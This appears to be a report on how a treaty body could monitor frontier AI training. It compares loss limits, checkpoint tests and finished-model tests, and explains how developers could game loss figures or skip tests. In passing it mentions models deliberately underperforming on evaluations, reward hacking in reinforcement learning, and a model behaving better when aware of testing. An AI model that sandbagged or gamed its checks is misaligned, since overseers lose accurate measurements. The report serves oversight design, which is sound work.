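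Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Individual companies would make these commitments, but a treaty could make the limits binding. 机器之心 lists several of Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss: it summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

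Pachocki also concedes that pretraining loss has four weaknesses. It is difficult to compare across companies, it is not tied to evaluations that people can act on, it leaves out advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists these concessions in a review for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

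No model can get below the floor because some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's arbitrary choice of a variable name. The higher the floor, the larger the share of avoidable loss that a given improvement removes. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.60, but only about an eighth if it were 0.30.

Larsen and colleagues consider the problem of comparing losses across companies fairly mild, because a third party could build a shared dataset and test every company's models on it. For a horizon trigger, the more serious problem is that loss is detached from evaluations. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as remarking that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A treaty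 body could set a loss limit of 0.70, but there is no established way to work out what horizon a model at that loss would have.

### The break in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

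A forecast made just before the break would have been badly wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. Extending the steeper line back nine months gives a loss of about 0.88 in February. A forecaster who expected the old rate to continue from there would have predicted about 0.86 for November and would not have expected 0.76 until 2031.

It is just as uncertain when the next threshold will be reached. From the internal model's loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or about a year and a half at the old one. That range is too wide to be much help to a treaty body scheduling inspections. But the break in the trend makes only forecasts of future runs unreliable. Inspectors who measured the loss of a run in progress would have seen it fall faster than planned, which is a good reason to measure loss as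 well as extrapolate it.

The break may not be entirely real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. It also warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer, longer tokens, GPT-4o's loss would look too high, and part of the flat stretch before 2026 would be an artefact. Also, if OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code used as test text, later models trained in similar ways might predict it unusually well.

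The best check is a second company's curve on different data, and Anthropic published one on 4 December. Its values are on a different scale, so only the shapes can be compared. Based on the figures in 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The pace roughly doubled, though this comparison overstates the change a little because it ends with an unreleased model, and internal models run ahead of public ones. According to Techkoll, METR also found a faster decline at Anthropic in 2026, but the change was less distinct than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. Some acceleration therefore seems real, but the factor of seven may be specific to OpenAI.

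The sevenfold acceleration in loss also didn't produce a sevenfold acceleration in capability. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's index shows a break at the same point. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, roughly how much they gain from working longer, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have relied more on this skill before 2026 and more on better pretraining since.

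The mismatch would seriously mislead anyone who converts loss into hours. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year while frontier horizons doubled about every seven months, so loss fell by about 0.013 per doubling. Loss then fell by about 0.117 between February and November 2026, from which an inspector using that ratio would have inferred nine doublings, a more than 500-fold increase in horizons. But at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons grew about sixfold.

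### Equal loss, unequal horizons

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's curve in a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that developers can use to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. However, loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

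OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Index points can be roughly converted to hours using later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, 27.4 points more than o3, which came out 19 months earlier. A doubling of frontier horizons every 131 days best matched the record from GPT-5 onwards. If that rate held for the whole 19 months, horizons doubled about 4.4 times, or once for every 6.2 points. The last column below applies this conversion to the older models, so its figures are estimates from the index, not METR's measurements.

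| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Estimated horizon, relative to the first model in the family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 1 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 6 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 1 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 3 |

The conversion assumes that a point on the index was worth as much in 2024 as in 2026, which may be wrong. Still, with the old seven-month doubling time, the estimated gap between GPT-4o and o3 would be more than fourfold.

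Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5, released during that period, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling trend back to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives a horizon of about eight minutes. Frontier horizons therefore grew roughly 18-fold while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly the same.

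Such similar losses suggest that some of these models share a pretrained base or have very similar bases. If so, a developer can make a much more capable model without a new pretraining run, and an oversight body that monitors only pretraining would have no run to inspect or stop.

The 12-fold gap probably overstates the error inspectors would face today. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more computation when the model is in use, and reasoning tokens all came within a few months of each other. None of these lowers pretraining loss, and overfeed.news reports Pachocki as saying that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Post-training changed less between the first two Sonnets, and the estimated horizon grew only 1.4-fold. Loss is a better guide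 when a company trains its next model with much the same post-training as its last, but inspectors wouldn't know in advance whether a developer was about to make another change as large as the one behind o3.

Faisal reports Kaplan's view that pretraining loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 fit this view, since both had far less reinforcement learning than o3 and the one with the lower loss was more capable. A treaty meant to keep task horizons below 167 hours needs an upper bound.

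### What companies would do under a loss limit

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, whereas a company that wanted a worse score on a broad capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about it. 机器之心 describes several methods that needn't harm the finished model. Developers usually reduce the size of each training step towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could add a second training objective or replace next-token prediction with another objective. They could also leave the training data in a different format from the test text.

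Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example. One could surely build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z.

Another version would be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a true log-perplexity of 0.70, the threshold of Pachocki's "transformative" range, but its developer trains it to give one token in every hundred of the test text a probability of one in a billion. Each of those tokens adds 20.7 to the total, so the average becomes (99 × 0.70 + 20.7) / 100 = 0.90, about the level of GPT-4o.

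An auditor who checked the loss on each token would catch that trick. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and datasets, and perhaps to train the model briefly themselves to bring out abilities the company has hidden. They expect auditors to notice flagrant cheating, but it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to predict several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer, and either change could make it impossible to compare its loss with the limit.

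The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much more afterwards, or even move some next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this would also be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards), and a flaw in even one of them can teach the model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers intended.

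Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit, which looks for behavior that conflicts with people's intentions, on four models that went through post-training at the same time. Lower scores mean less misalignment. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest base model, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model but not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it supports only the half of the argument about base models.

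OpenAI worries about the opposite risk. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that reasoning see less of it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitoring AI systems to improve too. Neither company's data shows which danger is greater. Either way, the shift into reinforcement learning would weaken the link between loss and horizon that inspectors rely on for a horizon trigger.

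### Unused progress and the case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a loss limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI. Apart from gaming, their main concern is that companies would keep improving their pretraining methods while the limit stopped them from using the improvements. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has the same worry. Someone could steal or leak the unused methods. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, the next training run could make up much of the delayed progress at once.

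The figures from compute-based forecasting give an idea of the size of that jump. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year and the exponent is 0.454, the improvements made during a one-year limit would multiply the horizon by 3.5^0.454, or about 1.8, with no additional compute. If methods now improve 35-fold a year, which is one possible explanation for the fast growth of 2026, the factor is about 5. At that rate, a company whose best model had a 40-hour horizon when the limit began could pass 167 hours with its first run after the limit ended, with no intermediate model to serve as a warning.

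This objection to a limit isn't decisive. As Larsen and colleagues point out, nearly every way of slowing AI lets some potential progress build up, and a later burst of progress makes the limit harmful only if the burst outweighs the time gained. Governments might also keep the limit in place or relax it gradually. Larsen and colleagues would be much more favourable to a limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods, though compliance with that restriction is considerably harder to verify than a loss value.

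They also find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems despite the loss limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown needs other measures too, and that a loss limit would be useful mainly as a first standard that governments and companies could add to. Kaplan likewise wants to keep loss as an early warning, alongside a capability score for the trained model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

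### Reading loss during a run

Even without a loss limit, a treaty body can use loss readings to correct the forecast on which it approved a run. Suppose the company with the 27-hour model applies to use 1.5 times as much compute, with a recipe it describes as twice as efficient. Effective compute would triple, and with an exponent of 0.5 the forecast is 27 × 3^0.5, or about 47 hours. That is under the 53-hour ceiling for a typical error of a factor of 2, so the body approves the run.

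Partway through, the inspectors compare the loss curve with that of the company's previous model. They find that the new run needs only a quarter of the operations to reach each loss value, so the recipe is four times as efficient, not twice. Effective compute is now on track to reach six times the earlier level, and the forecast rises to 66 hours. Because the inspectors learn this during training rather than from a test of the finished model, the body could still order the company to stop at half the planned compute, which would bring the forecast back to 47 hours.

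This comparison avoids most of the problems with comparing companies. Both curves come from one developer, and the inspectors can require the same test text and tokenizer for both. Keeping the text secret makes it harder for the company to tamper with the result. The inspectors still have to check that the two runs use the same training objective and similar learning-rate schedules. They also have to assume that an efficiency gain visible early in the run lasts to the end.

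The corrected forecast holds only if post-training stays the same. Anthropic apparently improved its post-training between Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which multiplied the estimated horizon by about 2.3 at equal loss. If the company made an equally large improvement, the 47-hour forecast would become 109 hours. A change as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3 would raise it to around 550 hours, more than three times the trigger, without changing the loss curve.

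Inspectors can therefore treat an unexpectedly low loss as grounds to stop a run, but a high loss doesn't prove that the run is safe. Even a perfectly measured loss would leave the largest uncertainty in place. Inspectors can begin to reduce it only once the company starts reinforcement learning and has checkpoints that can attempt METR's tasks.

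## Testing checkpoints while training is under way

Inspectors can measure a model's task horizon during pretraining, before the run reaches reinforcement learning. The company can copy the partly trained model and put the copy through a shortened version of the remaining training. Inspectors can then test the copy on METR's tasks while the original run continues. They still have to estimate how much the company's full post-training will add to that horizon.

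### From a saved checkpoint to a decision

The company first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, as developers routinely do in case hardware fails. It then trains the copy with learning-rate decay, the shrinking of training steps that normally ends pretraining, and gives it a short post-training pass to teach it to follow instructions and use tools. This pass has to be the same at every test, or inspectors can't compare the results. The inspectors then run the task suite on the finished copy and fit a horizon in the usual way.

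The horizon measured after a short post-training pass will be too short, because the pass is much weaker than the company's full post-training. Inspectors can estimate the difference from the company's previous model. If that model has a horizon of 27 hours, but its pretrained base reached only 9 hours after the short pass, then full post-training produced a horizon three times as long as the short pass did.

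The company is now training a successor with three times the effective compute, and the forecast is a horizon of 47 hours. Halfway through, the finished copy has a measured horizon of 11 hours. Tripling that gives 33 hours, roughly what the company could achieve if it stopped pretraining now. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling effective compute in the second half of the run multiplies the horizon by 1.4, so the finished model should reach about 47 hours. This matches the forecast, so the run continues. If the copy's horizon had been 16 hours, the same calculation would give 68 hours. That is above the 53-hour ceiling for a typical error of a factor of 2, so the body could order the company to stop early.

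The tripling assumes that the new post-training will add no more than the old, and a forecast from loss has the same weakness. Inspectors could partly guard against this by asking the company to apply its newest post-training recipe to its previous base model. This would take one post-training run, which could be done before the new base exists, and would show how much the recipe adds.

### What an unfinished checkpoint hides

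A company might offer to skip the learning-rate decay and apply the short fine-tuning pass directly to the checkpoint. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of skipping the decay. They trained small language models on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete decay. They also took checkpoints at the same two points from a run planned for 160 billion tokens, before its learning rate had come down. All four models got the same brief fine-tuning on 100,000 examples.

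| Model | Accuracy on simple language tests | Easiest maths problems solved in at least one of 16 tries | Next-easiest maths problems, same measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 billion tokens, decay complete | 46.4% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 billion tokens, checkpoint from the longer run | 46.1% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 40 billion tokens, decay complete | 49.4% | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 40 billion tokens, checkpoint from the longer run | 49.1% | 9.4% | 8.7% |

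The checkpoints do almost as well as the finished models on the simple language tests, but at 40 billion tokens the checkpoint solves only about half as many maths problems as the finished model. The gap may be a different size for frontier models, which are far larger. Qi and colleagues also attribute part of it to repeated data in the shorter runs. Still, the error is dangerous because an undecayed checkpoint makes the run look safer than it is.

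Decaying the learning rate on a branch of a longer run seems to work about as well as planning the decay from the start. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) compares the two approaches on a one-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 46.2 on common benchmarks with a constant learning rate followed by a decay over the last 20% of training, and 46.3 with the conventional schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout. The company can therefore keep the main run at a constant rate and, whenever a test is due, branch off a copy and decay its learning rate.

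Inspectors should insist that the learning rate is actually decayed before a model is tested, although testing the undecayed model and adding a fixed correction would take less compute. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) offers some support for a fixed correction. It found that decay improved the loss by a constant 2.45%, even at ten billion parameters, in models that produce text by gradually filling in a masked or noisy draft. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) contradicts this for ordinary language models, which are closer to frontier models. It found that the gain from decay was larger for larger models, and generally also for higher learning rates and smaller batches. A correction measured on a small model would therefore be too small for a frontier run. Both papers also measure loss, not the ability to work through a task.

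### Predicting the finished model from part of a run

Forecasting from a test halfway through training requires only a twofold extrapolation in compute, which is small by the standards of published forecasts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extrapolates pass rates on one benchmark from models trained with less compute. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit used at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so the forecast for a model that solves 20% of problems would be between 17% and 24%.

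Task scores are less useful early in a run, when a checkpoint may fail every long task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead give the model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps, given the text before them. Patel and colleagues compute 80 such measures, for example how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model's predictions are uncertain.

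They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. Using checkpoints up to step 80,000, they predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. However, the new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks.

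On harder reasoning problems, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the measures but not the resulting accuracy. The errors were about 3% of each measure's range over a fourfold extrapolation in pretraining, and about 4% over a nearly twofold extrapolation in post-training. All these results come from one seven-billion-parameter model, and they didn't try the method on agents.

The idea could still suit long tasks. An inspector could take the record of a skilled person's month-long project and measure in minutes how well each checkpoint predicts the project's decisive steps, instead of letting the checkpoint work on the project for days. Nobody has shown how to convert such a measure into a task horizon. For now, it could be used between full tests to check whether progress is smooth.

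### How far apart the tests can be

The exponent determines how much the horizon can grow between two tests. With an exponent of 0.5, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, between tests if they are run at every doubling of effective compute. If they are run at every fourfold increase, it can grow by a factor of 2.

| Effective compute between tests | Horizon growth with exponent 0.454 | With 0.5 | With 0.7 |
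| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 times | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 times | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

At each test, the body has to leave room for this growth as well as for error. If the typical error is a factor of 1.5, the ceiling for a forecast is 86 hours. If the run is tested at every doubling, it could then continue as long as the checkpoint's horizon, corrected for full post-training, was below 86/1.4, or about 61 hours. If it is tested at every fourfold increase, the limit would be 43 hours. More frequent testing lets the body approve more training at the same level of risk.

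With a fixed number of chips, compute accumulates steadily, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In a four-month pretraining run, tests at every doubling could fall after two weeks, one month and two months, and at the end. Tests at every fourfold increase would fall after one month and at the end, leaving three months with no measurement. The first tests in either schedule cost little, but the halfway test is the most informative because the checkpoint already resembles the finished model while half of the training can still be prevented.

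Testing checkpoints more often doesn't help if the test is too noisy to detect the growth between them. For example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon covered more than a tenfold range. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't to bracket its ability, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

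Comparing two checkpoints is easier than measuring one, because errors in the tasks' human times affect both. Suppose the suite has 40 tasks near the model's horizon and each checkpoint attempts every task six times. With the slope from the invented example at the beginning (0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length), a horizon 1.4 times as long raises the success rate from 50% to about 57%. Chance alone typically produces a difference of 4.5 percentage points between two sets of 240 attempts, so one such step is barely detectable. Doubling the horizon raises the success rate to about 65%, which is easy to detect. Inspectors who test at every doubling should therefore fit a curve through all the checkpoints instead of relying on the latest pair.

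### A separate schedule for post-training

A testing schedule based on total compute could miss post-training completely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. This added so little to total compute that a rule requiring the next test when compute doubled would not have required one while the model learned to reason. Developers have since increased that share a lot, but a model could still gain a lot of ability from little compute.

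Khatri and colleagues also provide the best evidence that progress within this stage is predictable. They fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of C, the compute spent on reinforcement learning:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an eight-billion-parameter model, then continued training to 100,000. The later results followed the predicted curve closely. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

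The ceiling varied by only about 0.02 across three repeats of a run. If pass rates on METR's tasks varied the same way, a shift of 0.02 around the best ceiling of 0.61 would change the horizon by about 10%, again assuming a slope of 0.6. That error is small compared with the factor of 2 assumed before training.

The recipe matters much more. In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues switched the model's final layer to more precise arithmetic, and the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. By the same conversion, this change would have lengthened the horizon 1.5-fold. They also found that some methods, such as letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, improve it more slowly at first but reach a higher ceiling. Someone who saw only the early part of the 32,000-token run could easily have mistaken it for the weaker one.

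These experiments mostly used maths problems with answers that a program can check, plus some coding. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that forecasts were very reliable up to twice the compute in maths but varied more in coding and planning, where training was noisier. Forecasts may therefore be less reliable for METR's tasks, which require both coding and planning.

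The same paper shows that the predicted ceiling may be an artefact. A simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score, fitted the data about as well. The two laws diverge only beyond the data, and the flattening usually appears only far beyond the compute that most runs use. A treaty body shouldn't approve more reinforcement learning on the grounds that a fitted curve levels off.

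OpenAI's models provide a rough estimate of how often to test checkpoints during reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and the estimated horizon doubled. If compute was the only cause, each doubling of compute lengthened the horizon by a factor of at most 1.25. But the horizon grew about sixfold from GPT-4o to o1, the first model with heavy reinforcement learning, so checkpoints need the most frequent testing early in that stage.

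Testing at every doubling of reinforcement-learning compute automatically concentrates tests early in training. Going from 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours takes about six doublings, and the first three are complete by 12,000. The body should also require a test whenever the company changes its training recipe, adds a new type of training task or gives the model new tools, because the old curve no longer applies after such a change.

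### What rules have required

Early company policies set fixed intervals between tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for one at every sixfold increase. Both also called for a test every three months to catch progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic later extended its three-month interval to six. At the 2026 pace, frontier models' task horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

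The multiples also left a gap. If effective compute is counted from the last model tested, the company in the example would finish training without reaching either multiple, because its new run uses only three times the effective compute of its previous one.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define themselves, for instance by training compute, time or stage of development. *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes company frameworks as setting out how and when developers will test. In practice, most formal assessment comes late. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the current standard as assessing a single model when it is publicly deployed, and considers periodic assessments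 of a whole company much more promising.

Periodic assessments can also come too late. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, almost four months after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold concerns AI's contribution to research, not task horizons. But frontier horizons double about every four months, so if a similar delay applied to a horizon threshold, models could reach about twice the threshold before anyone reported that they had crossed it.

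### Cost, delay and access

Running the tasks doesn't take very long. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, it needs ten hours for a 40-hour task and about 42 hours for a 167-hour one. With enough chips, all 240 attempts can run at the same time. Elicitation and checks for cheating take more time, so METR's usual minimum of one to two weeks is realistic for each test.

A smaller task suite is faster to run but may not establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, hoping to get such a bound quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to establish a bound from testing alone. METR could still judge that the model was roughly on trend, partly because of further evidence from Anthropic. A treaty body that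 needs an upper bound must prepare its long tasks before the training run begins.

Training can usually continue during a test. In the two weeks after the halfway point of a four-month run, effective compute grows by about 23% and the horizon by about 11%. If the checkpoint fails, the body can order the company to stop training and delete the later checkpoints. A pause would prevent this small overshoot, but three two-week pauses would lengthen the run by more than a third and leave expensive chips idle. Pauses make more sense when the model is near the limit and early in reinforcement learning, when ability can grow quickly.

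Finishing the copies takes more compute than testing them. If decay takes the last fifth of a training run, a finished copy at the halfway point needs a decay branch as long as a tenth of the full run. This compute is extra, because the main run still has to cover the same stretch at its higher learning rate. Copies at a quarter and an eighth of the run add 5% and 2.5%, for a total of 17.5%. Testing at every fourfold increase instead, with copies at a quarter and a sixteenth of the run, would add only about 6%.

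A proposal on an online forum would reserve a fixed share of each large run's compute for oversight, including these tests. State or international inspectors would test for dangerous capabilities at various points and could pause the run at any time, though the company could appeal. The proposal doesn't specify the share. Based on the figures above, it would probably need to be about a fifth for tests at every doubling, including the short post-training passes, or less than a tenth for tests at every fourfold increase.

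Outside evaluators are gaining access but have no comparable power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

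Such teams could run checkpoint tests, since outsiders already test unfinished models. In September, METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 using API access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It recorded its observations on 23 September, and they became public almost seven weeks later, on 9 November. That delay is acceptable for informing the public but too long when results are needed to stop a training run, so evaluators would have to report to the treaty body immediately and confidentially.

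Someone also has to be able to act on the report. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether to continue training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so at least one leading developer accepts the principle.

### How a failed test would show

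Weak elicitation makes a checkpoint look less capable than it is. Inspectors could detect it by giving a second team the same weights and a different scaffold, and checking whether the horizon rises sharply. They could also use Patel and colleagues' measures. If a checkpoint predicts an expert's steps as well as a much stronger model does but fails the tasks, the short elicitation pass has probably missed some of its ability. A model might also perform badly on purpose. Briefly training it on the test tasks would help expose this, because a model that already has the skill should improve unusually fast.

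A late jump would appear as a result well above the curve through earlier checkpoints. Qi and colleagues' small models show how abrupt this can be. They trained models of one and four billion parameters on 80 billion tokens, then trained new ones on 160 billion. They put each model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then scored its most common answer in 16 tries at each maths problem. With the extra data, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 21.4% to 22.5%, and the larger model's from 20.0% to 34.8%. At 80 billion tokens, there was no sign in the scores that the larger model was about to pull ahead. On METR's tasks, the larger model's gain in log-odds would lengthen the horizon about 2.4-fold, whereas the exponent predicts 1.4-fold.

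Some jumps in the measured task horizon are harmless, such as one from 2 to 30 minutes in an early, weakly trained checkpoint, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with task length in that range. Above that range, the body should pause the run and retest if a result falls far from the curve, because the error margin that justified continuing no longer holds.

A company could also skip a checkpoint, or test one branch of post-training while it develops a stronger one elsewhere. The best evidence of either would be the company's compute records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all the compute they use, with details such as the user, type of work, model and data. An auditor could add up the training hours since the last test and see that a doubling had passed without another test. Dean and Larsen consider basic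 logging too easy to evade and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to catch a skipped test during pretraining, but a reinforcement-learning run as small as R1-Zero's could fit within the error. To find a hidden branch of that size, inspectors would have to compare the models staff use with the checkpoints the company submitted for testing.

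## Measuring the finished model and what a halt can still prevent

A treaty body could let every training run finish, test the model, and order a halt if the measured horizon was above the trigger. This rule would require no forecasts or checkpoint tests. Companies would probably prefer it, and there are good arguments for it.

### The case for waiting

A test of the finished model measures the system that people will use. Inspectors don't have to guess how much full post-training will add to a checkpoint, because the company has already completed it. They also don't have to choose an exponent to forecast the horizon from compute. For a run with 40 times the effective compute of a 27-hour model, the forecast was anywhere from 144 to 357 hours depending on the exponent, and a company that lost its permission to train because of such a forecast would have good grounds for an appeal. It could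 dispute a measurement too, but then both sides could run the tasks again.

Waiting until the model can be measured also lets runs go ahead that would have stayed below the treaty's trigger. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2, a body that accepts a 5% chance of crossing the trigger refuses every run with a forecast time horizon above 53 hours, even though most of those runs would have stayed below the trigger.

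| Forecast horizon | Chance that the model exceeds 167 hours |
| --- | --- |
| 60 hours | 7% |
| 80 hours | 14% |
| 100 hours | 23% |
| 167 hours | 50% |

Even at a forecast of 100 hours, about three refusals in four would be unnecessary, and these could delay AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI down but also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Naam's comparison also suggests that a model can exceed the trigger on METR's tasks while managing only much shorter tasks in a company's ordinary work.

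Testing a finished model also provides evidence that no forecast contains. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. In an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A treaty body with some discretion could weigh such observations alongside the horizon.

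### What has happened by the time the result arrives

The finished model's weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. If a thief copies the file before the halt, an order to the developer has no effect on the copy. If inspectors stop a run halfway, it also leaves weights behind, but they belong to a weaker model.

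The developer may also have started using the model before inspectors finish testing it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that companies increasingly use AI systems to build their next versions. If staff start using a model on the day training ends and inspectors need two months to test it, the company gets two months of code, training data and experimental results from a model above the trigger. An order can stop further use, but it can't undo what the company's researchers have already learned.

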